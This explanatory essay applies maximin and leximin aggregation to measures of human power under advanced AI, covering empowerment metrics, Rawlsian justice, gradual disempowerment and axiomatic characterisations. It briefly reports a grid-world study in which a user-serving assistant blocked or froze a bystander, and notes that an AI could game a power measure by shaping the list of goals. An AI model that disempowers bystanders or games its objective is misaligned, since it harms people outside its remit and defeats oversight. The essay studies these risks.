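# Maximin and leximin aggregation of human power under advanced AI

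## What does it mean for an AI system to help the least powerful person first?

Maximin and leximin are rules for ranking situations by how well people fare in them. Maximin ranks a situation higher if its worst-off person is better off. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Economists and philosophers developed both rules to judge distributions of income, wellbeing or, in John Rawls's theory of justice, basic goods. Some AI safety researchers now want AI systems to preserve or increase human power, meaning how wide a range of goals a person could attain if they pursued them. Both rules can also rank distributions of power.

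An AI system needs a rule to help the least powerful person first only if its actions affect more than one person, as most real systems' actions do. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for the manager's colleagues, even if it doesn't intend to.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids that contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and some movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured how much influence the bystander's moves had over what happened next, compared with a world in which the assistant acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how its objective defined help. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the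 user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In some layouts the assistant stayed on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started out boxed into a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. Toy grids are weak evidence about how often this happens elsewhere, but they show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without malice or unusual conditions.

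The obvious fix is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds the two people's influence with equal weights. They looked at 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The joint objective raised the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user reached significantly fewer goals. The team chose equal weights but sees no ground truth about whom to prioritise. An AI system that acts among many people must still rank options that give different people different amounts of power. An aggregation rule ranks them by combining everyone's level of power under each option.

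### Measuring one person's power

The older of the two main measures, empowerment, comes from communication theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world and its later observations as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the actions can carry about what follows:

E = max I(A; S)

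Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is the resulting state, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits an observer of S learns about A. The maximum is taken over all the ways of choosing actions. If nothing the person does makes a difference, E is zero. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the actions can produce. A person in a room with four doors to four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors open onto the same corridor, there are only three outcomes, and the person has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

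The formula does not include what the person wants. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it can see. This ability increases the agent's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, regard the missing link to goals as a serious gap, since the ability to attain goals is arguably a large part of what power is. Their alternative starts from a list of possible goals, each of them a condition that the person might want the world to meet. For every goal g they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The answer, C(g), lies between 0 and 1 and is the person's goal-attainment capability. Individual power combines the capabilities:

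I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), which makes one reliable route to a goal count for more than several unreliable ones. A person who is sure to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits, so the four doors are again worth 2 bits.

The measures differ when results are uncertain. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons. In the first setup, each button leads to its own certain result. In the second, each button leads with equal probability to one of two results of its own, so there are four possible results and the person can't guarantee any of them. Empowerment is 1 bit in both setups, because the result always shows which button the person pressed. Goal-attainment power, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit in the first setup and log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits in the second.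 Heitzig and Potham's measure also relies on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so having very many options can lower a person's power. An AI system that maximised empowerment would give the person as many options as possible.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (November 2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the disagreement between empowerment and goal-attainment power can be arbitrarily large. In one of their cases, an AI system must choose between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals, seven switches and three time steps. On the first interface, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. These eight options over three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of the goals, and the person can't reach any of them. On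 the second interface, the switches do nothing, but the person can bring about whichever goal they like. Only 13 histories are possible there (one of four goals at one of three steps, or nothing at all), so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. Goal-attainment power is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. An AI system that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first interface.

Under a rule that helps the least powerful first, this error does more damage than a badly chosen interface. Someone who is stuck at the switchboard and can't attain anything would score 9 bits and be helped last.

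Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed that case to make a point, but they also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every outcome in these environments counted as a goal, so no useless switches could arise. Even there, the ranking of states by empowerment agreed only moderately with the ranking by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Goal attainment looks like the better guide to who is powerless, but its numbers depend on the list of candidate goals, and an AI system that can influence that list could game the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

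It is an assumption that one person's bits can be compared with another's. Oberman (2026) observes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who moves about freely each have an advantage that the other lacks.

### Sum, maximin and leximin

If we grant the assumption, we can describe a situation by a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where person i has xᵢ bits of power. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (D'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) defines the three rules below for any numerical measure of how people fare, such as a measure of their opportunities or their happiness.

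- **Sum.** x is better than y if x₁ + … + xₙ is greater than y₁ + … + yₙ.
- **Maximin.** x is better than y if the lowest number in x is greater than the lowest number in y. If the two are equal, x and y tie.
- **Leximin.** Sort each list from lowest to highest and find the first place at which the sorted lists differ. The list with the higher number there is better. Two lists tie only if they are identical once sorted.

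Suppose that an AI system has four policies open to it, and that they leave three people with these amounts of power, in bits:

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 3rd |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2nd |
| C | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 4th |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1st |

One bit is a sure choice between two goals, and nine bits is a sure choice among 512. The sum ranks C first, mainly because of person 3's nine bits. Person 1 has only two goals to choose between under C, but the sum gives this no special weight, and gains to the other two people make up for it. Maximin rules out A and C, whose lowest level is 1, and ties B with D, whose lowest level is 2. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the higher levels. B and D have equal second-lowest levels, but D's third is 6 and B's is 2, so leximin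 ranks D first. It ranks C last, because C ties with A at the lowest level and has 4 against A's 5 at the second-lowest.

Maximin ties B and D, even though going from B to D gives person 3 four more bits and takes nothing from anybody. A system that followed maximin could toss a coin between the two, because the rule compares only the smallest number in each list. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) describes maximin as insensitive to changes for everyone except the weakest agent, and introduces leximin to allow finer distinctions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, maximin is indifferent between (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Leximin ranks the second list above the first because its middle number is larger, and the third above the second because its last number is larger.

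Leximin always ranks a change as an improvement if it gives someone more power and leaves no one with less. This can be proved by listing everyone's power from lowest to highest, before and after the change. No entry in the list is lower afterward, because everyone who was at or above a given level still is. At least one entry is higher, because the total has risen. The first entry that differs is therefore higher in the new list, so leximin ranks the new list above the old one.

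"First" means that the lowest level of power takes priority, whoever holds it, and doesn't refer to the order in which an AI system helps people. Sorting the levels ignores who holds each one, so (2, 2, 6) and (6, 2, 2) are equally good, and the person at the bottom under one policy may be near the top under another.

D'Aspremont and Gevers note that leximin makes sense only if levels are comparable from one person to the next, whereas the sum requires comparable units. If the measure had understated person 1's power by 3 bits under every policy, correcting it would raise every total by 3, and the sum would still rank C first. Leximin would switch from D to A, because A would become (4, 5, 5) and D would become (5, 2, 6), with person 2 alone at the bottom. If we instead keep the original levels but count goals rather than bits, A becomes (2, 32, 32) and D becomes (4, 4, 64). The sum ranked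 A above D in bits, 11 to 10, but it ranks D above A in goals, 72 to 66. The maximin and leximin rankings don't change, since whoever has more bits also has more goals. A system that uses leximin therefore doesn't need a precise value for an extra bit, but an error in one person's level can change whom it helps.

No numerical score reproduces the leximin ranking over all possible lists, a result that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) credits to Moulin. This matters for AI systems because so many of them learn by maximising a single number. A weighted sum of the sorted levels comes close if the lowest level has weight 1, the next α and the one after α², with α small. At α = 0.1 the policies score 1.55 (A), 2.22 (B), 1.49 (C) and 2.26 (D), which is the leximin order. But a large enough gain at the top can still outweigh a small loss at the bottom. The list (1.9, 2, 20) scores 2.30 and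 beats D, although its lowest level is lower than D's. The weighted sum converges to leximin only as α goes to zero.

### Priority and equality

Neither rule minimizes inequality. A system that sought the smallest gap between people would choose policy B, which is perfectly equal, but leximin ranks D above B even though D has a gap of 4 bits between the most and least powerful people.

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) gave the distinction its standard form. It begins with a case of Thomas Nagel's in which a parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The parent can move either to a city where the second child would get special treatment or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. One reason to choose the city anyway is that it reduces the inequality between the children.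 Another is that the second child is badly off, which would be just as strong a reason if there were no first child to compare with. Parfit called the view based on this second reason the priority view.

A change that helps nobody shows the difference between the two. Taking four bits from person 3 in D and giving them to no one produces B. Anyone who thinks equality is good in itself has to say that B is better than D in at least one respect. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that it isn't better in any respect. Some egalitarians reply that they never recommend such a change, because the loss always outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) did not accept this defence, because a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that neither maximin nor leximin ever favours a pure cut like this one.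 Leximin forbids it, while maximin ranks B and D equally and so gives no reason to make the cut but doesn't rule it out.

Leximin is an extreme version of the priority view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually express the priority view as a sum in which an extra unit counts for less the more a person already has. Heitzig and Potham's objective for whole populations is a sum of this kind. Under such a sum, a large enough gain for better-off people can justify a tiny loss for the worst-off person, which leximin never allows.

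Priority and equality favor the same option in many choices. If one bit is moved from person 3 to person 1 under policy A, which gives (2, 5, 4), the change is an improvement by both leximin and egalitarian standards. A wide gap in power can also keep the weaker person's power low if the stronger person uses their options to get in the way. Heitzig and Potham's measure can capture that harm as a lower power level for the weaker person, because it computes each person's capabilities under a model of how everyone else behaves. An egalitarian may object to person 3's advantage in D even if it makes nobody else's goals harder to reach, but leximin gives that objection no weight.

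## Why should everyone be guaranteed some power?

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to goods that include some kinds of power. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, asked how a society's main institutions should divide the benefits and burdens of living together. He compared people's shares by their primary goods, which help people with almost any plan of life. *Primary goods, social* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) lists five kinds: basic liberties such as freedom of thought and the political liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect.

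Human power is broader than the powers and prerogatives of office, which cover the authority of a judge or a factory manager but not a person's general ability to get things done. Savings, a passport and a free choice of job also widen the range of goals a person could attain. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) adopts a definition of power as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", which would describe primary goods almost as well. Human power is therefore closer to a summary of what all of a person's primary goods let them do.

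Rawls proposed two principles for distributing these goods. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that people can compete for on fair terms, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged, called the difference principle, covers inequalities of "income, wealth, powers and prerogatives", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. For example, a fire chief's authority to close roads satisfies it if no other way of organising the fire service would leave the people with the fewest goods better off.

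The difference principle is close to maximin, but Rawls treated the least advantaged as a social group, such as unskilled workers. He compared the typical prospects of such groups, so one exceptionally unlucky person does not set the minimum. He also stated a leximin version, which moves on to the next least advantaged group once the lowest can't gain any more, but he doubted that it would often matter.

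### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment in which representatives of free and equal citizens must agree on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents, class, religion or aims, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls thought three features of this choice made it reasonable to use maximin, which means choosing the society whose worst position is best. The parties have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any position, they care little about gains beyond what his principles already secure, and the alternatives could leave them in positions they could hardly accept, such as slavery. He did not recommend maximin for risky choices in general.

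The economist John Harsanyi thought that a rational chooser would maximise the expected level instead. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions, some of them medical, and pointed to a theory that he had published before Rawls's first paper on the subject. In that theory the chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If the n people in a society have utilities u₁, …, uₙ (numbers for how good their lives are for them), the chooser's expected utility is

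(1/n)u₁ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the society's average utility. For a fixed population, the society with the highest average is also the one with the highest sum.

How far this departs from maximin depends on what a bit of power is worth. If every bit is worth the same, C is the best gamble among the policies A (1, 5, 5), B (2, 2, 2), C (1, 4, 9) and D (2, 2, 6), with an expected 4.67 bits. But a first bit may matter far more than a ninth. If each extra bit is worth half as much as the one before, so that x bits have a utility of 1 − 2⁻ˣ, the expected utilities are 0.813 (A), 0.750 (B), 0.812 (C) and 0.828 (D). D now comes first, as it does under leximin. As with the priority view's sum, gains for better-off people can still outweigh a small loss at the bottom. So someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument can have a strong reason to insure against having almost no power, but not a reason to refuse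 every such trade.

Rawls replied that not knowing one's position is no evidence that all positions are equally likely. He thought the assumption of equal likelihood was too weak a basis for a choice that permanently settles the prospects of a person and their descendants. He added that the parties must be able to keep their agreement, and someone who gambled on a high average and ended up with nothing might be unable to. Harsanyi's side can answer that maximin does not avoid the problem of probabilities, since following it means choosing as if one were almost certain to end up in the worst position.

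In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls put less weight on the lack of known probabilities and more on the unacceptable outcomes and the small value of gains above a secure minimum. These considerations support a floor better than they support maximin, because a society that guaranteed everyone a decent minimum and then maximised average utility would also rule out the unacceptable outcomes. Rawls's argument against such a society relied mainly on reciprocity, the idea that people who have more should not gain at the expense of people who have less. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) defends the difference principle with a more personal version of reciprocity than Rawls accepted, in which it matters whether particular individuals are worse off than they could have been. A floor already deals with the fear of ending up with nothing,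 so anyone who wants the least powerful to have as much power as possible, and not merely enough, needs some argument of this sort.

### Earlier proposals to distribute freedom

The nearest precedent for leximin over power is *Real Freedom for All* (1995) by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. He distinguishes formal freedom, the right to do something, from real freedom, which also requires the means. In his free society, the law protects people's rights and everyone owns themselves. Within those limits, the person with the least opportunity to do whatever they might want to do has as much opportunity as possible, then the person with the second least, and so on. Because opportunity is defined by what people might want, teaching them to want less doesn't make them freer. Heitzig and Potham's list of possible goals has a similar effect.

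Van Parijs concluded that everyone should receive the highest unconditional basic income that society can sustain. He valued people's external resources at market prices, reasoning that a resource's price reflects what others give up when one person has it. But price is a poor measure of what a particular person can do with a resource, so he needed a separate provision for people with disabilities.

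In the lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Amartya Sen objected to Rawls's use of primary goods, such as income, to compare how well off people are. A wheelchair user and a runner may have the same income, but the runner can get into more buildings. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do and be. This supports measuring power by the goals people can attain rather than by their resources, but it leaves open how to combine different people's capabilities. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes control over one's political and material environment, and she argues that everyone should have at least a threshold level of each capability.

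A person can have many attainable goals and still be at someone's mercy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit described freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. This is a problem for any measure of power based on predictions of other people's behaviour, since a slave whose master is predicted to stay kind may score well. Bales distinguishes domination from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Raising the lowest individual level of power guards most directly against incapacitation, but it could do nothing to prevent domination or disenfranchisement.

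### What advanced AI would change

People have much of their power today because others need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human labour and cooperation. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues give rentier states as an example of weaker dependence, since their governments live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

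No AI system has to seize power in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that hand decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits. States automate their police and armies, partly to keep up with other states, and strikes, protests and refusals to obey orders then become much less effective. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

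A small group could also use the same technology to take control. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of projects that large must persuade their workers that the project is at least acceptable. With a large enough AI workforce, a few people could carry out such a project, or a coup, without persuading anybody. People in other countries could lose out too. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the north.

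None of this is inevitable. Hadshar lists forces that push the other way, including competition that gives consumers access to ever better models, and AI tools that make direct democracy easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because one would also have to explain why the available ways of correcting it fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain this by arguing that money, votes and public opinion can each be used to weaken the others. Their evidence consists mostly of historical analogies, so it shows how people could lose their leverage but not how likely this is.

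If people lost the power that comes from being useful, a guaranteed minimum would have to replace some of it. Money alone would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments depend on the state more than ever, while the state no longer depends on them. Someone who would lose their income for joining a protest can attain many goals as long as they don't protest. A guarantee worth having would therefore let people object, organise, appeal or leave without losing the means to live, even if they have nothing to offer in return.

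That last condition creates a problem for Rawls's theory, which presents justice as fair terms among people who cooperate. If human labour adds almost nothing, the better-off could deny that they owe others anything for their contribution. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on another of Rawls's grounds, that principles of justice apply to institutions with a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. This ground seems stronger here because institutions affect people whether or not anyone needs their work.

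### Can the difference principle govern power?

Rawls applied the difference principle to only some forms of power. The basic liberties, including the political ones, take priority over it, so a larger income for the least advantaged does not justify removing them. A score in bits does not include this priority. If an AI system could raise the lowest level from 2 bits to 3 by ending elections and handing out more money, maximin would favour doing so. Rawls's general conception of justice, which treats all primary goods alike, also allows such trades, but he reserved it for conditions in which a society cannot yet secure equal liberties.

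The natural repair is to treat the liberties as constraints and apply maximin to the power they leave open, much as Van Parijs does with self-ownership. Rawls gives this some support. He distinguished liberty from the worth of liberty, which depends on a person's capacity to advance their ends, and he wanted institutions to maximise that worth for the least advantaged. This is close to maximin over human power within a fixed set of rights. Rights alone would also do little against gradual disempowerment, in which people still vote but the state depends less and less on their cooperation. Gabriel suggests that the list of basic liberties may need to grow, for instance to include protection against invasive surveillance and manipulation.

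Power differs from income in another way. Everyone's income can rise at once, but if one person decides whether a town builds a dam, nobody else does. Rawls allowed inequalities because they can enlarge the total and so raise the bottom, but this reason doesn't apply when the total can't grow. Suppose Ana and Ben might each want to build the dam or to stop it, and neither can predict the other's choice better than a coin toss. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, Ana has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit if she decides. Ben then gets the result he pursues only half the time, so he has log₂ (0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. If they draw lots for who decides, each gets their way with probability 0.75 and has log₂ (2 × 0.75²) ≈ 0.17 bits.

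Maximin therefore ranks the lottery above Ana's rule, giving no weight to the 0.83 bits Ana loses. When power is positional in this sense, putting the least powerful first means sharing power, which seems right. Rawls similarly wanted the political liberties to have roughly equal worth for everyone. But plenty of power is not positional. A person who learns to read, for example, can attain more goals without taking any from their neighbours.

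Rawls's difference principle is harder to apply to a single AI system than to a society. Rawls meant it for the basic structure, the main political, legal and economic institutions taken together, not for each choice someone makes within them. Gabriel replies that some AI systems have become part of that structure because they help decide who gets parole, credit, housing or welfare. Under the difference principle, such a system should leave the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would, a higher standard than improving on the status quo. Gabriel finds the case for extending the principle to other AI systems inconclusive. An assistant that books meeting rooms for one office is surely outside the basic structure, but the same model might be part of it if it served hundreds of millions of people.

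Even where the principle applies, Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that satisfying it in each separate decision need not satisfy it for society as a whole. Suppose one AI system allocates jobs and another allocates housing, and each determines how many goals Ana and Ben can attain with certainty. The jobs system can let them attain 3 goals each, or let Ana attain 2 and Ben 10. The housing system can let them attain 3 each, or let Ana attain 10 and Ben 2. If each system applies maximin to its own decision, both choose the equal option, and Ana and Ben end up with 6 goals each, or 2.58 bits. If both systems chose the unequal option, Ana and Ben would have 12 goals each, or 3.58 bits.

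Other rules have this problem too. Paseau and Saunders (2015) show in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two distributions can each be fair in isolation but unfair together, although Wintein and Heilmann (2018) reply in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* that some theories based on cooperative game theory avoid the problem. Maximizing the plain sum also avoids it in the example, because each system would choose its unequal option, which totals 12 goals rather than 6, and everyone would be better off.

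The best reply to Franke is that an AI system should consider everything a person can attain, including what other systems provide, and not just what it provides itself. The measure of human power already does this. But considering totals is not enough. If the jobs system has settled on 3 goals for each person, the housing system can bring the totals to (6, 6) or (13, 5), and maximin still picks (6, 6). The jobs system faces the same choice with the two people's positions swapped. The systems reach (12, 12) only if they decide together, or if the first to decide anticipates the other's choice. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may achieve more than fairness rules inside separate algorithms. Those policies do act on society as a whole, but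 to protect power as well as income, they require citizens to have some influence over the state that pays them.

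## Which fairness principles lead to maximin and leximin?

Maximin and leximin also follow from a short list of general conditions, called axioms, without a veil of ignorance or an account of social cooperation. In the 1970s, several economists proposed axioms that a fair ranking of situations should meet and proved which rankings meet all of them. Anyone who rejects the resulting rule must therefore reject at least one axiom. The economists were mostly thinking about wellbeing, but their proofs use only lists of numbers, so they apply equally well to power measured in bits.

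### Four axioms

Let x and y be lists of power levels for the same n people. We write x ≽ y if x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y if x is better, and x ∼ y if they are equally good. The ranking must be transitive, so if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, state the axioms in roughly this form:

- **Anonymity.** If x contains the same numbers as y in a different order, then x ∼ y.
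- **Strong Pareto.** If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every person i, then x ≽ y. If also xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one person j, then x ≻ y.
- **Separability.** People whose level is the same under both options don't affect the ranking. In symbols, if xᵢ = yᵢ and x′ᵢ = y′ᵢ for everyone in some group, while xⱼ = x′ⱼ and yⱼ = y′ⱼ for everyone outside it, then x ≽ y exactly when x′ ≽ y′.
- **Hammond equity.** If yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ for two people i and j, and everyone else has the same level in x and y, then x ≽ y.

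Separability would let an AI system rank bus routes in one city without knowing how much power people have in another. The sum and leximin satisfy separability, but maximin does not. Maximin ranks (1, 2) and (1, 3) equally, but if the first person has 9 bits instead of 1, it ranks (9, 3) above (9, 2).

Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, is the most demanding of the four. If a change raises a worse-off person and lowers a better-off person who stays better off, the principle requires the result to rank at least as high as the original, however much each person gains or loses. So (1.01, 1.02) must rank at least as high as (1, 9), even though one person gains only a hundredth of a bit and the other goes from a sure choice among 512 goals to a choice between about two.

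### A proof for two people

Anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity together imply leximin. For two people the proof takes only a few lines. Anonymity lets us write the lower number first in each list, so that x₁ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y₂. There are four cases:

1. If the lists are now identical, then x ∼ y by anonymity.
2. If x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂, then x ≻ y by strong Pareto.
3. If x₁ > y₁ and x₂ ≥ y₂, then x ≻ y, again by strong Pareto.
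4. If x₁ > y₁ and x₂ < y₂, choose a number z₁ between y₁ and x₁, and let z = (z₁, x₂). Since y₁ < z₁ < x₂ < y₂, Hammond equity gives z ≽ y. Strong Pareto gives x ≻ z, because x has more in the first place and the same in the second. By transitivity, x ≻ y.

Any other pair of lists fits one of these cases once we swap x and y. The ranking always matches leximin's, and leximin satisfies all three axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

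Case 4 is the key step. Take x = (2, 3), y = (1, 9) and z = (1.5, 3). Hammond equity implies only that z is at least as good as y. Strong Pareto implies that x is better than z, so by transitivity x is better than y.

### From two people to any number

Hammond proved the general theorem in 1976, drawing on work by Steven Strasnick. In the version that d’Aspremont and Gevers give in their 2002 survey, a complete and transitive ranking of all lists of n real numbers satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin. The theorem doesn't assume separability.

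Hammond equity only covers conflicts between two people, but it spreads to larger ones. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved a general result of this kind, and the policies A (1, 5, 5) and B (2, 2, 2) from the earlier table show how the spreading works:

- Raise person 1 from 1 to 1.3 and lower person 2 from 5 to 2. Hammond equity ranks (1.3, 2, 5) at least as high as A.
- Raise person 1 to 1.6 and lower person 3 from 5 to 2. Hammond equity ranks (1.6, 2, 2) at least as high as (1.3, 2, 5).
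- Raise person 1 to 2. By strong Pareto, B is better than (1.6, 2, 2), and so B is better than A.

If a thousand people rather than two started at 5 bits, then by the same argument with smaller steps, it would be better to take 3 bits from each of them to give one person a single bit. Someone might accept Hammond equity for two people without noticing that it commits them to this.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved two theorems in a slightly different framework, where a rule takes everyone's levels under every option and returns a ranking of the options. They assume a finite group of people, at least three options, and a rule that handles every possible combination of bounded levels. In one theorem, leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, a strict form of Hammond equity (with x ≻ y in place of x ≽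 y) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's levels under those two.

Independence and strong Pareto together imply that only an option's list of levels matters. Two policies that produce the same list therefore tie, even if one of them ends elections. This is another reason to treat basic liberties as constraints.

The other theorem assumes independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, but not Hammond equity. It also assumes that only levels can be compared between people. The only rules that satisfy these assumptions are leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which puts the best-off person first. D'Aspremont and Gevers add an axiom that simply rules out leximax.

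### What each rule has to compare

If only levels are comparable, a ranking must stay the same when we put all the levels through the same strictly increasing function φ, such as φ(x) = 2ˣ, which converts bits into numbers of goals. Such a ranking can't depend on the sizes of gains and losses. In a move from (1, 9) to (2, 3), the worse-off person gains 1 bit and the other loses 6. In a move from (1, 3) to (2.9, 2.95), the worse-off person gains 1.9 bits and the other loses 0.05. But a strictly increasing function that sends 1, 2, 3 and 9 to 1, 2.9, 2.95 and 3 converts the first move into the second, so the ranking must treat them alike.

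A tie is also impossible. If (2, 3) tied with (1, 9), then (1.5, 3) would tie with (1, 9) for the same reason. (2, 3) and (1.5, 3) would then be equally good, which violates strong Pareto. Separability extends the argument to cases with bystanders. The worse-off person therefore either always wins or always loses conflicts of this kind.

Ranking by the sum requires comparable gains but not comparable levels, so the ranking stays the same if we replace each xᵢ by aᵢ + bxᵢ, where b is positive and the same for everyone and aᵢ can differ between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the sum is the only rule with this property that also satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Their proof adapts one by John Milnor. Take (1, 6) and (3, 4), which both add up to 7. Subtracting 1 from person 1's score and 4 from person 2's in both lists gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), which tie by anonymity,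 so the original lists tie too. The same procedure, repeated if necessary, shows that any two lists with equal totals tie.

Combined with results from d’Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 survey, this gives the following picture:

| What we can compare between people | Changes to the scores that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's scores go through their own increasing function | One fixed person decides |
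| Gains and losses only | xᵢ becomes aᵢ + bxᵢ | Sum |
| Levels only | xᵢ becomes φ(xᵢ) | Leximin, leximax |
| Levels, gains and losses | xᵢ becomes a + bxᵢ | Leximin, leximax, sum |

All rows assume independence and strong Pareto, all but the top row assume anonymity, and the bottom two also assume separability. The bottom row requires at least three people and doesn't specify how to break ties in the sum. Priority-weighted sums, such as Heitzig and Potham's, don't appear in the table because their rankings can change with the choice of zero or unit, so they need a scale on which both are meaningful.

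Which row applies to human power depends on whether a gain of one bit counts the same at every level. Going from 2 goals to 4 and going from 256 to 512 are both gains of one bit, but the first adds 2 goals and the second adds 256. If there is no reason to prefer either scale for measuring gains, the levels-only row seems right, and leximin follows for anyone who accepts separability and rejects leximax. In 1977, D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that it was natural to stop at comparing levels, because they thought an observer who can compare people at all needs little more to compare their gains too.

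### Sudden reversals and missing scores

An arbitrarily small change to a list can reverse its leximin ranking against another list. Consider the lists (2, 2), (1.5, 2), (1.33, 2) and so on, where the kth list is (1 + 1/k, 2). Leximin ranks all of them above (1, 5) because their lowest levels are higher. The lists converge to (1, 2), which leximin ranks below (1, 5). This violates continuity, which requires that if every list in a convergent sequence is at least as good as (1, 5), the limit is too. Maximin satisfies continuity, and in this example it ties (1, 2) with (1, 5).

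Bosmans and Ooghe showed that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, continuity, Hammond equity and weak Pareto, under which a change is an improvement if everyone gains. Anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to choose between continuity, which maximin satisfies, and strong Pareto, which leximin satisfies, because no ranking satisfies all four.

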